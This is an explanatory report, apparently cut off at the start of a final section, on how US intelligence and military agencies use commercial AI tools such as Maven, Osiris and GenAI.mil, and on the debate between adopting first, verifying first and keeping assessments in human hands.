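# Government Use of Commercial AI Tools for Intelligence Analysis, and Whether the Trust Placed in Them Is Earned

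## What the tools do and what an intelligence assessment is

Government agencies, including intelligence services, armed forces and police forces, buy commercial artificial-intelligence software to help their staff search, score, summarise and interpret information. Such programs are analytic tools, meaning software that processes information for someone who must then reach a judgement.

The US government was using AI for intelligence work before chatbots became popular. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which ran drone video through image-recognition software. Two years later the Silicon Valley firm Rhombus Power used generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) to summarise evidence about Chinese fentanyl traffickers for American agencies. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes that operation and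 the secretive experiments that followed it. Since then, far more people have gained access to these tools, and the software does a far larger share of the writing. An official can now get a fluent answer to almost any question in seconds, often before anyone has measured how frequently such answers are wrong. People disagree about when it is reasonable to rely on the answers without that measurement.

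### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tools search and sort. Primer AI, an American company, sells a search product that covers 100 languages and sources such as Telegram, Reddit and Discord. It turns online posts into a list of possible breaking events, with the people, organisations and places involved, and an analyst decides what to open. This sorting, or triage, matters because there is more material than anyone can read. The CIA already had software of this kind before 2024 that alerted analysts during their off hours. The alert could not describe the event because the details were classified, so it just told analysts to come in and look.

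Agencies have also built their own search tools, but the distinction between search tools and chatbots is fading. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER search application held more than 50,000 defence policy documents. In June 2026, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2026) announced that it was closing GAMECHANGER and moving the search function to a portal of commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. (The office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to a November notice reposted by Newsroom America.)

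A classifier attaches a label or a number to an item such as a photograph, a message or a person's record. Project Maven began as a classifier that marked possible militant hideouts in drone footage for people who were considering attacks. Rhombus Power sells a broader system that draws on more than 5,000 data streams in 250 languages, including news and satellite images. After many steps of processing, the government customer gets a probability or an alert, for example that a North Korean missile launch is imminent. Bajak reports that the company gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine an 80 percent probability four months before it happened.

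A data-fusion platform joins many databases and sensor feeds in one view, and it may also rank or recommend items. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists its inputs as radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources. Commanders get a single picture of the battlefield and can call up lists of targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders), ranked by strategic importance, along with the friendly unit best placed to strike and the munitions to use. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

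American forces used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure measures speed but does not show how many of the targets were the right ones.

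Maven also contains other companies' products. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of it in late 2024. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred the company and brought in OpenAI and others. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures in August 2026. A commander might see the same product name on the screen even though the underlying model has changed.

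Chatbots are the newest kind of tool. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and generates a reply piece by piece. The user enters a question, perhaps with documents attached, and the chatbot answers in prose. The CIA built Osiris, a chatbot for analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies, using models from several commercial providers, which it would not name. Osiris works on public and commercially available data, writes annotated summaries, and lets the analyst ask follow-up questions.

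The Pentagon's equivalent for everyone else is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work", and wanted people to be able to pick whichever they liked for a task. That preference may well be sound, but it doesn't measure how often either tool makes errors.

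### From a question to an assessment

An intelligence assessment is a reasoned judgement about an uncertain matter, written for a decision-maker, with its sources and uncertainty stated. A search result or a satellite photograph with a box drawn around a tank is not an assessment. To see the steps between such material and an assessment, suppose the White House asks whether a foreign army massing on a neighbour's border will attack before the end of the year.

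Intelligence agencies must first collect information. *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating the work of observing and interpreting events to a service that can go where they cannot. For the border question, case officers recruit a source with access to the foreign leadership. Satellites photograph the staging areas. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, listens to the army's radio traffic.

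Most of this is unusable as it arrives. Linguists or software translate the intercepts into English, and image analysts or a classifier count the vehicles. The next step is triage, where the NSA sees a large role for AI. Its cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, spoke in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) of using AI to "triage so much more" of what the agency takes in.

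At this point an analyst has a few dozen items that seem to matter and has to decide what they mean, which is unlike searching. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing your pieces and slipping in pieces from another box. The army may be massing as a bluff. The recruited source may be lying, or may believe something false that the leadership wanted spread.

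There may also be no answer to find yet. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a classic essay by the CIA's longtime head of estimates, discusses a question very like this one, the chance of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia. Kent points out that the answer might have been unknowable, because the Soviet leaders might not have made up their minds. A database can't contain a decision that nobody has made. Kent thought the analysts still had a duty to study the situation closely, decide how likely an attack was, and find words that would convey exactly that judgement to the reader.

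Kent also describes how the Office of National Estimates wrote a first draft from the agencies' written contributions. About twenty specialists on the Soviet Union, its satellites and Yugoslavia then worked on it, and a senior board presided over the nearly final text. Today's version of the border question would go through a similar round of argument if it became a formal national estimate, and a shorter one if the White House wanted an answer by the evening. Either way, the reader has seen almost none of the raw material and has no practical way to check it.

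### The tradecraft standards

Because the reader of an intelligence assessment cannot check it, American intelligence agencies have written rules about what it must contain. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive replaced a 2007 version, and ODNI has amended it since. It does not apply to purely law-enforcement information, so it does not cover a detective who gets a name from a face-recognition program.

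Analysis has to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. It also has to meet nine tradecraft standards, which in plain words are these:

1. Describe the sources, data and methods behind a judgement, and how good they are.
2. State how uncertain the major judgements are, and explain why.
3. Keep the underlying information apart from the analyst's own assumptions and judgements.
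4. Weigh other explanations and outcomes, and name the signs that would point towards them.
5. Be relevant to the reader and address what the findings imply.
6. Put the main message first and support it with clear logic, acknowledging significant evidence against it.
7. Explain whether the judgement has changed since the last product on the subject.
8. Make the most accurate judgement that the information allows, without dodging the hard ones.
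9. Use maps, charts and pictures where they would convey the point better than text.

Only the eighth standard concerns accuracy. Most of the others concern whether a reader can see how the analyst reached a judgment, so a lucky guess could meet the eighth and fail the first four.

For the second standard, ODNI requires analysts who state a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms, with each term tied to a range of percentages.

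| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale excludes 0 and 100 percent. Its bands vary in width, and "likely" covers everything from slightly above 50 percent to 80 percent.

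Likelihood, which concerns the event, is also separate from confidence, which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst might write that an attack is likely, and then, in another sentence, that confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one source of uncertain loyalty. Under the directive, analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

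### Some terms for error

A *false positive* is a case that the tool flags even though the thing sought is absent, such as a milk lorry marked as a missile launcher. How much false positives matter depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases examined in which the thing sought is present. People often get this wrong, so the arithmetic is worth working through.

A classifier might catch 99 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flag 1 percent of other vehicles. If an analyst runs it on a million vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, it will flag 99 launchers and 9,999 other vehicles (1 percent of the remaining 999,900). Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,098 flagged vehicles is a launcher, yet the seller can truthfully call the product 99 percent accurate. At a military depot where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, about 92 percent of the same software's flags would be correct.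 An accuracy figure from a seller's test is therefore of little use until the buyer knows how common the target was in the test data.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 in 100 of them happen. Nobody can judge calibration from one case. Rhombus Power gave the invasion of Ukraine an 80 percent chance and it happened, but a forecaster who gave every war scare an 80 percent chance would have done equally well in that case. Judging the system would require all its forecasts, including those for attacks that didn't happen.

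A language model *hallucinates* when it presents a false statement as fact, for example by citing an embassy cable that doesn't exist. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told Bajak that for this reason the models are best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". The usual remedy is *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. For example, the record might show which intercept a sentence rests on, when it was recorded, and which program translated it. Mulchandani wanted analysts to be able to "mark out with absolute certainty where the information comes from". This is harder when a summary blends forty reports into one paragraph, even if every statement in it is true.

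*Automation bias* is a user's tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. For example, an officer might approve the fortieth target on a list after only a glance because the first thirty-nine looked fine. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that human approval of targets could become a "mere formality" in this way.

### How many people use them

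GenAI.mil has the largest reported user numbers, but they conflict. On 12 June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two weeks later CDAO said that more than 1.6 million people had used the portal at least once. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Mazol's figures suggest that Michael said "every day" when he should have said "at least once". They are also the most useful, because they separate regular users from people who logged in and left.

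That same week, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Two million users in a week is inconsistent with a total of 1.7 million people, unless the two officials were counting different things, such as sessions or accounts instead of individuals.

None of these counts measures intelligence analysis. The Pentagon says ChatGPT Mil, its version of the OpenAI product, helps with unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. One suggested use is filling out travel forms, and someone who does that counts the same as someone who summarises reports on a foreign army. This may change soon, since Mazol said the department will also put the leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

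Maven is closer to this report's subject. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, growth that Mazol tied to the war with Iran. In 2025, the Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an expansion of licences across the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October.

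NSA figures are scarcer and older. GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats* quotes Timothy Haugh, who led the agency until April 2025, as saying that it had tried generative AI with more than 7,000 analysts within a year and had over 170 projects. Many of those projects were for learning. Defense One (2026) noted that an NSA official discussed access to new models in August 2026 without saying which ones the agency already uses. The deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants to field newer systems faster and promises that a human will always "double-, triple-check" the output. In the remarks that ExecutiveGov reported, though, the purpose of the checking is compliance with the law, and a lawful summary can still be wrong.

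The public count of Osiris users is "thousands" of analysts, as of May 2024. The CIA has been more open about its plans. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without humans, whereas Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. A report that an analyst corrected before it went out would be a much smaller step. In July the agency reorganised its technology and purchasing offices, partly to buy commercial products more easily, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

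Ellis expects all of the CIA's analytic platforms to include AI "coworkers" within two years. The coworkers will flag trends, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. They will also help to draft an assessment's key judgements, which are its main conclusions and the part that a busy reader is most likely to read, but Ellis says that they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

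## Three views on when an agency should rely on these tools

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts some use of AI by intelligence agencies, but they disagree about what must happen before an analyst or a commander relies on it. Under the *adopt-first view*, agencies should deploy AI tools quickly and correct errors as they appear in use. Under the *verify-first view*, an agency should wait until someone other than the seller has measured the tool's accuracy on the task. Under the *human-judgement view*, tools can help find material, but people should form the assessment, however well the tools score.

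These positions overlap. Someone can want both a test beforehand and a human author afterwards, and the senators who argue for verifying first also want the Pentagon to use more AI. Since January 2026, though, American policy has leaned heavily towards adopting first.

### Adopt first, correct in use

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It commits the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defence Department, to becoming an "AI-first" force. Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that races reward speed, so officials must treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want.

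The orders require the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with sellers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat that speed as a primary criterion. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. This could mean that testing is itself a blocker, or that something is blocking testing. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the first reading. In a speech that month, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in these areas as "operational risks".

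Hegseth does have a plan for finding errors. Operators get the tools early and report back "within days not years", and developers release fixes. The AI office then measures how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and funding depends largely on those figures. The office also reports every month on how fast the flagship projects deploy. None of these measures is an error rate. The office could define "mission impact" to include one, but a heavily used system can still make many mistakes. The memo does call for a benchmark of "model objectivity", but the benchmark is aimed at ideological "tuning" by AI companies, which is a small part of what can go wrong in a summary of intercepted messages.

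CIA Director John Ratcliffe made a similar case on 30 June 2026 at a summit held by Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company. According to his prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), the CIA used to take up to 24 months to acquire a technology for the whole agency and at least nine more to assess its security, by which time the product was out of date. Ratcliffe wants to complete most purchases within six months and counted nearly 400 in the last half-year. He said the CIA would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course rather than wait for a risk-free approach that "doesn't exist".

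That is a good argument against a three-year queue but a much weaker one against a three-week test, which Ratcliffe didn't discuss. The nine-month step was also a security assessment, meant to establish whether a product is safe to put on a secret network. A product can pass it and still misread a third of the documents it is given. Ratcliffe also cited successes, including the capture of Venezuela's president and the rescue of an American airman in Iran, and credited the rescue to technology. He didn't say in the speech whether commercial AI played a part in either.

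President Trump had turned the same preference into an order on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national-security staff "without delay". It gave them until early October to revise their purchasing so that those staff no longer have worse tools than the public. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

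The description fits the emphasis, but Trump also requires "rigorous" measures to assure reliability, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for these by the same early-October deadline, so some officials were speeding up purchases while others were still writing the test methods. The published text doesn't order agencies to finish testing a product before anyone relies on it, though a classified annex may.

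### What the case for speed rests on

The volume of data is the strongest of the premises. The Pentagon's stated aims for putting commercial models on its classified networks, quoted in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), begin with the wish to "streamline data synthesis". In a blog for the *Times of Israel*, Keenan says the CIA's experiments have sped up the synthesis of reporting and found faint signals that analysts would otherwise miss, but gives no measurements. In triage, the alternative to an imperfect tool is often that nobody reads the intercepts at all, so a tool that misses a third of the important messages could still be a large improvement.

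The same premise gives less support for relying on tools that write. If an official asks a chatbot to summarise ten reports that an analyst would otherwise have read, the chatbot has to be compared with the analyst, and missing a third of the material would be a disaster.

The next premise concerns America's rivals. Trump writes that they build AI for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Ratcliffe said the country that best harnesses technology will determine the global future, and that it would be fair to call the abilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, recalls that the CIA was already concerned about Soviet advances in artificial intelligence in 1964.

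Competition does put an agency that delays at a disadvantage. But the fastest adopter doesn't necessarily win, because a rival that fields an unreliable tool gets unreliable results. A Chinese agency that skips testing gains an advantage only if its tools turn out to be good enough anyway, or if it finds and fixes their faults sooner than it would have through testing.

The view also relies on the fact that human analysts make mistakes, which neither Hegseth nor Ratcliffe spells out. In September 1962 Sherman Kent's office judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the missiles were already arriving. Forty years later American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A tool doesn't have to be perfect to beat that record. But showing that it does better requires comparing its error rate with the analysts' on the same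 task, and an agency that adopts the tool first has not yet measured the tool's error rate.

Finally, some faults only show up in use, and nobody can list them all in advance. A seller may have tested its translation software on news articles, while the agency uses it on poor recordings of soldiers joking in a regional dialect. Hegseth expects rapid cycles in which failure speeds up learning, and Trump wants "rapid experimentation and validation" across many possible uses.

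### Who notices the error

All of this depends on somebody noticing the errors. An error on a travel form is easy to notice because the form comes back. An assessment that an attack is unlikely may take months to prove right or wrong, and it may never be settled. If the software ranks the decisive intercept 4,000th on a list and the analyst stops reading at 50, the mistake never becomes visible.

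Learning in use works well when reviewers catch most of a tool's serious errors, but badly when they miss most of them. Suppose a hypothetical agency produces 10,000 machine-written summaries a week and 2 percent contain a serious error, so 200 are bad. If reviewers catch 90 percent of those, 20 get through. If they catch 30 percent, 140 get through, and the agency will also believe its tool is much better than it is, because it has counted only 60 errors.

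Officials reply that people remain in charge. Trump makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI and orders training on what the models can and can't do. The NSA's deputy director has promised that a human will check the output two or three times. Trump's memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as detecting, analysing and repairing failures in AI systems. An agency needs to do this work if it plans to correct errors while using the tools. But the term appears only in the list of definitions, and none of the published orders makes any agency responsible for the work.

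A more careful version of the view would sort tasks by how much error is acceptable in each. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA technology chief who compared the models to a drunk friend, made this distinction in an interview with Fortune (2024). He thought generative AI was excellent for creative work, but not yet for precise mathematics or designing an aeroplane, where "close enough" doesn't work. The models have improved a great deal since, so his examples may be out of date, but the principle still holds and would let agencies move fast on most of their work. In his speech two years later, Ratcliffe didn't divide tasks this way.

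### Verify before relying

In September 2026 three Democratic senators demanded investigations into two reported failures. The first was a strike in Minab, Iran, in which a targeting system reportedly used outdated map data. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the second, an operation that the military called off after a false report, prepared with AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

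The senators oversee much of this work. Mark Warner is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, Jack Reed holds the same position on Armed Services, and Chris Coons leads the Democrats on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. They wrote to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they accused the agencies of prioritizing AI acceleration and "experimentation" over "effective governance".

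The senators argue that lives are at risk, since a false item in a targeting system can lead to a strike. They also argue that if American intelligence becomes known for machine-made errors, the public and foreign partners will stop believing its sound reports too. They blame a Pentagon strategy that treats governance requirements as obstacles and Trump's revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's framework for AI in national security. They wrote that "Move Fast and Break Things" may suit social-media memes but risks grave miscalculation when applied to intelligence.

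The senators asked for unrestricted access for the inspectors general, who are the agencies' internal watchdogs, and for more public disclosure of what the inspectors find. They also asked whether AI-enabled targeting has failed in other significant, undisclosed cases. This last request may be the most valuable, because two reported failures aren't enough to establish a failure rate, and IANS notes that the senators' published material didn't independently establish even those two. An inspector who could count both the failures and the uses could calculate that rate, which neither the Pentagon nor its critics can currently show.

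The letter has two weaknesses as a statement of the verify-first view. The senators mostly ask for inquiries after the fact, and the standard they do set is impossible to meet. They want tradecraft to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but every tool makes some errors, as does every human analyst. Ratcliffe's remark about the perfect being the enemy of the good is a fair answer to that demand. It would be more defensible to require a known error rate that is low enough for the use.

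Coons and Reed came closer to this in June with their Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) lists the bill's requirements, including rigorous testing before fielding, impact assessments for higher-risk AI, and a human operator who can switch an autonomous system off. The bill would also direct the Pentagon to maximise its use of AI. But the testing clause refers to "these weapons", and the impact assessments are meant to protect civil liberties. A chatbot that summarises intercepts for an analyst isn't a weapon, so the summary leaves it unclear whether anyone would have to test it.

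A June 2025 research paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) addresses decision support more directly. The Pentagon's guidance calls for AI that is "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, and governable", but the paper argues that these general qualities are far from enough. People need a high degree of confidence in a prediction about a military tool before it informs a decision in the Situation Room. Some individual programmes have excellent measurements, but these scattered results don't answer the wider question.

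### What a test would require and how long it would take

Suppose an agency wants a language model to summarise intercepted messages about the army on its neighbour's border. To test the model, the agency would first write down what counts as a serious error, such as reversing who gave an order to whom, or dropping a date. It would then draw several hundred old intercepts at random, including the dull ones, which make up most of what the tool will process. Analysts who know the material and don't work for the seller would check the tool's summaries. Other analysts would summarise the same messages without the tool, which would supply the human error rate missing from the adopt-first argument.

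The agency should also set the acceptable error rate before it sees the results. A tool that helps choose targets needs a lower rate than a rough sorting tool, which can be wrong fairly often.

How long this takes depends mainly on how rare the errors have to be. If 300 randomly chosen summaries contain no serious error, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. (At a true rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean summaries is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent.) At twenty minutes a summary, the checking takes 100 hours, which two analysts could finish in under two weeks. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 clean summaries, which would take 10,000 hours to check, or roughly five years of one person's work.

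The verify-first view therefore accepts a short delay for ordinary uses and a long one for dangerous uses, which its supporters think is right. The pressure to shorten the delay will be greatest for dangerous uses, because a commander in a war wants the targeting tool today and can wait for the travel-form assistant.

Testing is harder because the models keep changing. A test applies only to the version tested, and Hegseth wants each new model in service within 30 days of its release. That leaves time for a two-week test but not a five-year one, and a month later there may be another version. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so testers would at least know when to start again.

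Supporters of rapid adoption can still object that testing before launch misses the faults that matter. The reported problem at Minab was old map data, and software that passes every test can later be given an outdated map. This is a serious objection to testing only once, and a reason to check the data as well as the model and to keep checking after launch. But it is not a good reason to skip the first test, which would catch other faults.

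An agency can also use a tool without relying on it. It can run the software alongside its analysts for a month and compare their answers, but send readers only the analysts' version. With translation software, the agency could see where it fails on material such as jokes and dialects without anyone acting on its mistakes. The analysts would save no time during the trial, but this option considerably weakens the claim that agencies must deploy tools in order to learn.

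Warner answers the charge of delay by arguing that governance helps adoption. In a February 2026 statement, the Office of Senator Warner noted that two of the administration's offices had described AI governance as one of the "fundamental enablers of effective AI usage", and called on Congress to make it binding. The argument has some merit, because an officer who knows that a tool errs once in 500 summaries can use it more boldly than one who has only heard that it's impressive.

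In letters released in March by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the senators also asked AI companies which models the Pentagon had received and on which networks. They asked whether anyone had trained or tested those models for autonomous killing or for bulk surveillance of Americans, and with what results.

Both camps support monitoring, so the gap between them is smaller than their language suggests. Hegseth wants feedback from the field, and a sensible tester would too. They disagree about whether a bad result, or the absence of any result, can stop a deployment. Under the January strategy, a board charged with removing obstacles can waive a testing requirement that Congress hasn't written into law, but the strategy creates no equivalent board that can block a deployment.

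### People should form the assessment

Some critics think a good test score would not solve the main problem. Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, made this case in the CIA's in-house journal in June 2026. Pfaff argues that earlier technology, such as satellites and databases, gave analysts more to work with but left the reasoning and arguing to them. A language model takes part in the reasoning, because it can suggest hypotheses, determine what a summary leaves out, and connect the facts into a story.

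It can do this before an analyst has weighed any evidence. In the border example, an analyst asks a chatbot why the army might be massing and gets three explanations: an exercise, a bluff, or an invasion. The analyst tests all three carefully. But perhaps the leadership fears a coup and wants those regiments away from the capital. The analyst doesn't test that explanation because the chatbot left it out. A reviewer looking for false statements would find none, since every sentence the chatbot wrote was reasonable.

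Pfaff expects other effects to build up slowly. Analysts may give confident prose too much weight, particularly when they are short of time. Junior analysts learn the job by having older colleagues criticize their drafts, and they will get less of this if a chatbot does it instead. Analysts who consult the same model may drift towards the same mainstream reading, although the tradecraft standards require them to weigh alternatives. Analysts gradually go from interpreting events themselves to approving or rejecting the machine's interpretation.

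The drift towards one reading can do harm even when the tool is more accurate than the analysts. Suppose five analysts independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. The majority will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If all five instead follow a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, each analyst makes half as many errors, but the group's error rate rises from about 6 to 10 percent. The true loss would be smaller, because real analysts read the same reports and share assumptions, so their errors are never fully independent. Pfaff recommends using several models alongside human judgement, which would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

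Pfaff considers AI well suited to filtering large amounts of data and to translating, and doesn't propose a ban. For other uses, Pfaff wants analysts to mark which parts of a product came from AI and to describe the prompts they used. Pfaff also wants agencies to require dissent and devil's advocacy, train analysts in the tools' limits, and review cases in which AI-derived judgements proved wrong.

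In the article, Pfaff argues from theories of how people think in groups and with tools, and reports no measurements of working analysts. Pfaff says that AI cannot think, and adds that a language model, if asked, will generate an explanation that it can produce patterns but no new knowledge. This step is poor because a model's description of itself is learned text, and is no evidence of what the model can do. The rest of the argument doesn't need it, because a chatbot that reasoned superbly would influence an analyst's framing even more.

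### "Not good enough yet" is a different complaint

Critics of these tools often conflate the claim that the tools make too many mistakes with the claim that reasoning and responsibility should stay with people even if the tools make very few mistakes. These claims would need quite different evidence.

A coalition of more than 30 civic groups made the complaint about mistakes in February 2026, when it asked the government to remove the chatbot Grok from federal agencies. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes the coalition's charge of "persistent and escalating failures related to accuracy, neutrality, and safety". Such a charge can become false within months, so people who rely on it have to keep testing the chatbot and should drop the charge if a later version passes a fair test.

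The case for human responsibility, by contrast, would hold even if a tool beat the CIA's analysts on every test anyone could devise. A president about to order an attack may still want to question somebody who understands the evidence and whose career depends on having been honest about it. If intelligence is delegated work, as Martin says, it is hard to delegate it to something nobody can hold to account.

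Accountability also requires records. Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump in October about reports that he had spent hours with Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, which is a question for an intelligence assessment. The lawmakers argue that the prompts and answers are presidential records, which belong to the public. Their claim does not depend on how good Grok's answer was. Wilkinson adds that federal agencies must keep AI results they rely on in decisions, but that each agency judges when a use is important enough to count.

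Civil-liberties groups raise an objection about rights and privacy that is separate from both claims. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses Trump's references to constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". Better accuracy doesn't answer this objection and might strengthen it, since a surveillance tool that never misidentifies anyone is more powerful.

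Officials who want speed talk about responsibility in much the same words as their critics. Trump holds commanders accountable, and Ratcliffe told the Amazon audience that "only people can decide" what to do, according to both the prepared text and the version that Insurance Journal (2026) reported. But Ratcliffe's wording allows a director to rely on a machine-written assessment, because a person still decides what to do, whereas Pfaff would ask who worked out what the evidence meant. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" fall somewhere in between, since they are to help draft key judgements without doing the analysts' thinking. It will be hard for an outsider to tell whether the analyst or the AI did the thinking behind a given draft.

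Military practice is also changing. Insurance Journal reports that the Pentagon's revised principles, published in June, envisage letting AI initiate an action while a human monitors it. Until then, humans took the first step. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the plan to put commercial language models across the Pentagon's networks as a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority." ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that some military leaders have called for caution and guardrails while the administration pushes for more AI.

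The strongest objection to the human-judgement view is that it may lead to more deaths. If a verified tool is right more often than the analysts, an agency that insists on the analysts' reasoning accepts more wrong assessments in order to have a person behind them. This objection seems decisive for some tasks, such as counting tanks, where nobody benefits from having a person do the work less accurately than a classifier would.

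The case for relying on test results is weaker for a national estimate. A tester can recount the tanks in thousands of images and score a tool's answers. But a particular foreign leader rarely decides to invade a particular neighbour, and conditions differ each time, so it would take decades to show that a tool predicts these decisions better than specialists do. During those decades the agency would still need people who can recognise a bad answer, and it would have fewer of them every year if it let its junior analysts stop practising. The human-judgement view is therefore strongest on the questions that are hardest to test, and its holders would do better to focus on those questions than to defend human authorship of everything.

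### Six questions of fact

This dispute is partly about values, and no experiment will settle how much a president should care about having a person to question. But each side also relies on claims about how the tools, their users and the agencies behave.

1. **Do sellers' accuracy claims hold up when somebody else runs the test?** If they usually do, an agency that skips its own test loses little. If error rates jump on unfamiliar data, the adopt-first view has understated its risks.
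2. **Can a government buyer inspect what it has bought?** An agency that can't learn how a product works or when it changed will struggle to verify it beforehand, and will also struggle to trace the errors it finds in use.
3. **What makes people trust the output?** The Pentagon steers money partly by how much staff use a system. That makes sense if people drift towards accurate tools, and much less sense if a fluent style or the word "intelligence" in a product's name is enough to win them over.
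4. **Do people catch the errors?** The adopt-first view leans on this more than on anything else. Both controlled experiments and real failures bear on it.
5. **Does the output amount to an intelligence assessment?** A tool that states its sources and uncertainty properly, and weighs other explanations, would weaken Pfaff's case for keeping analysis in human hands, though not the case for human responsibility.
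6. **Do rules and oversight bodies make agencies check?** Trump's memorandum already requires testing. If agencies carry out the tests they owe, the senators need only argue about the order of events, but if the tests don't happen, another rule requiring them won't help much.

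## Whether sellers' accuracy claims hold up under independent testing

An advertised accuracy figure can mislead a buyer for reasons besides the base rate. The seller usually chooses the test data, sets the product's sensitivity, defines what counts as an error and decides which cases to leave out. Each of these choices can change the figure substantially.

### How a seller arrives at a figure

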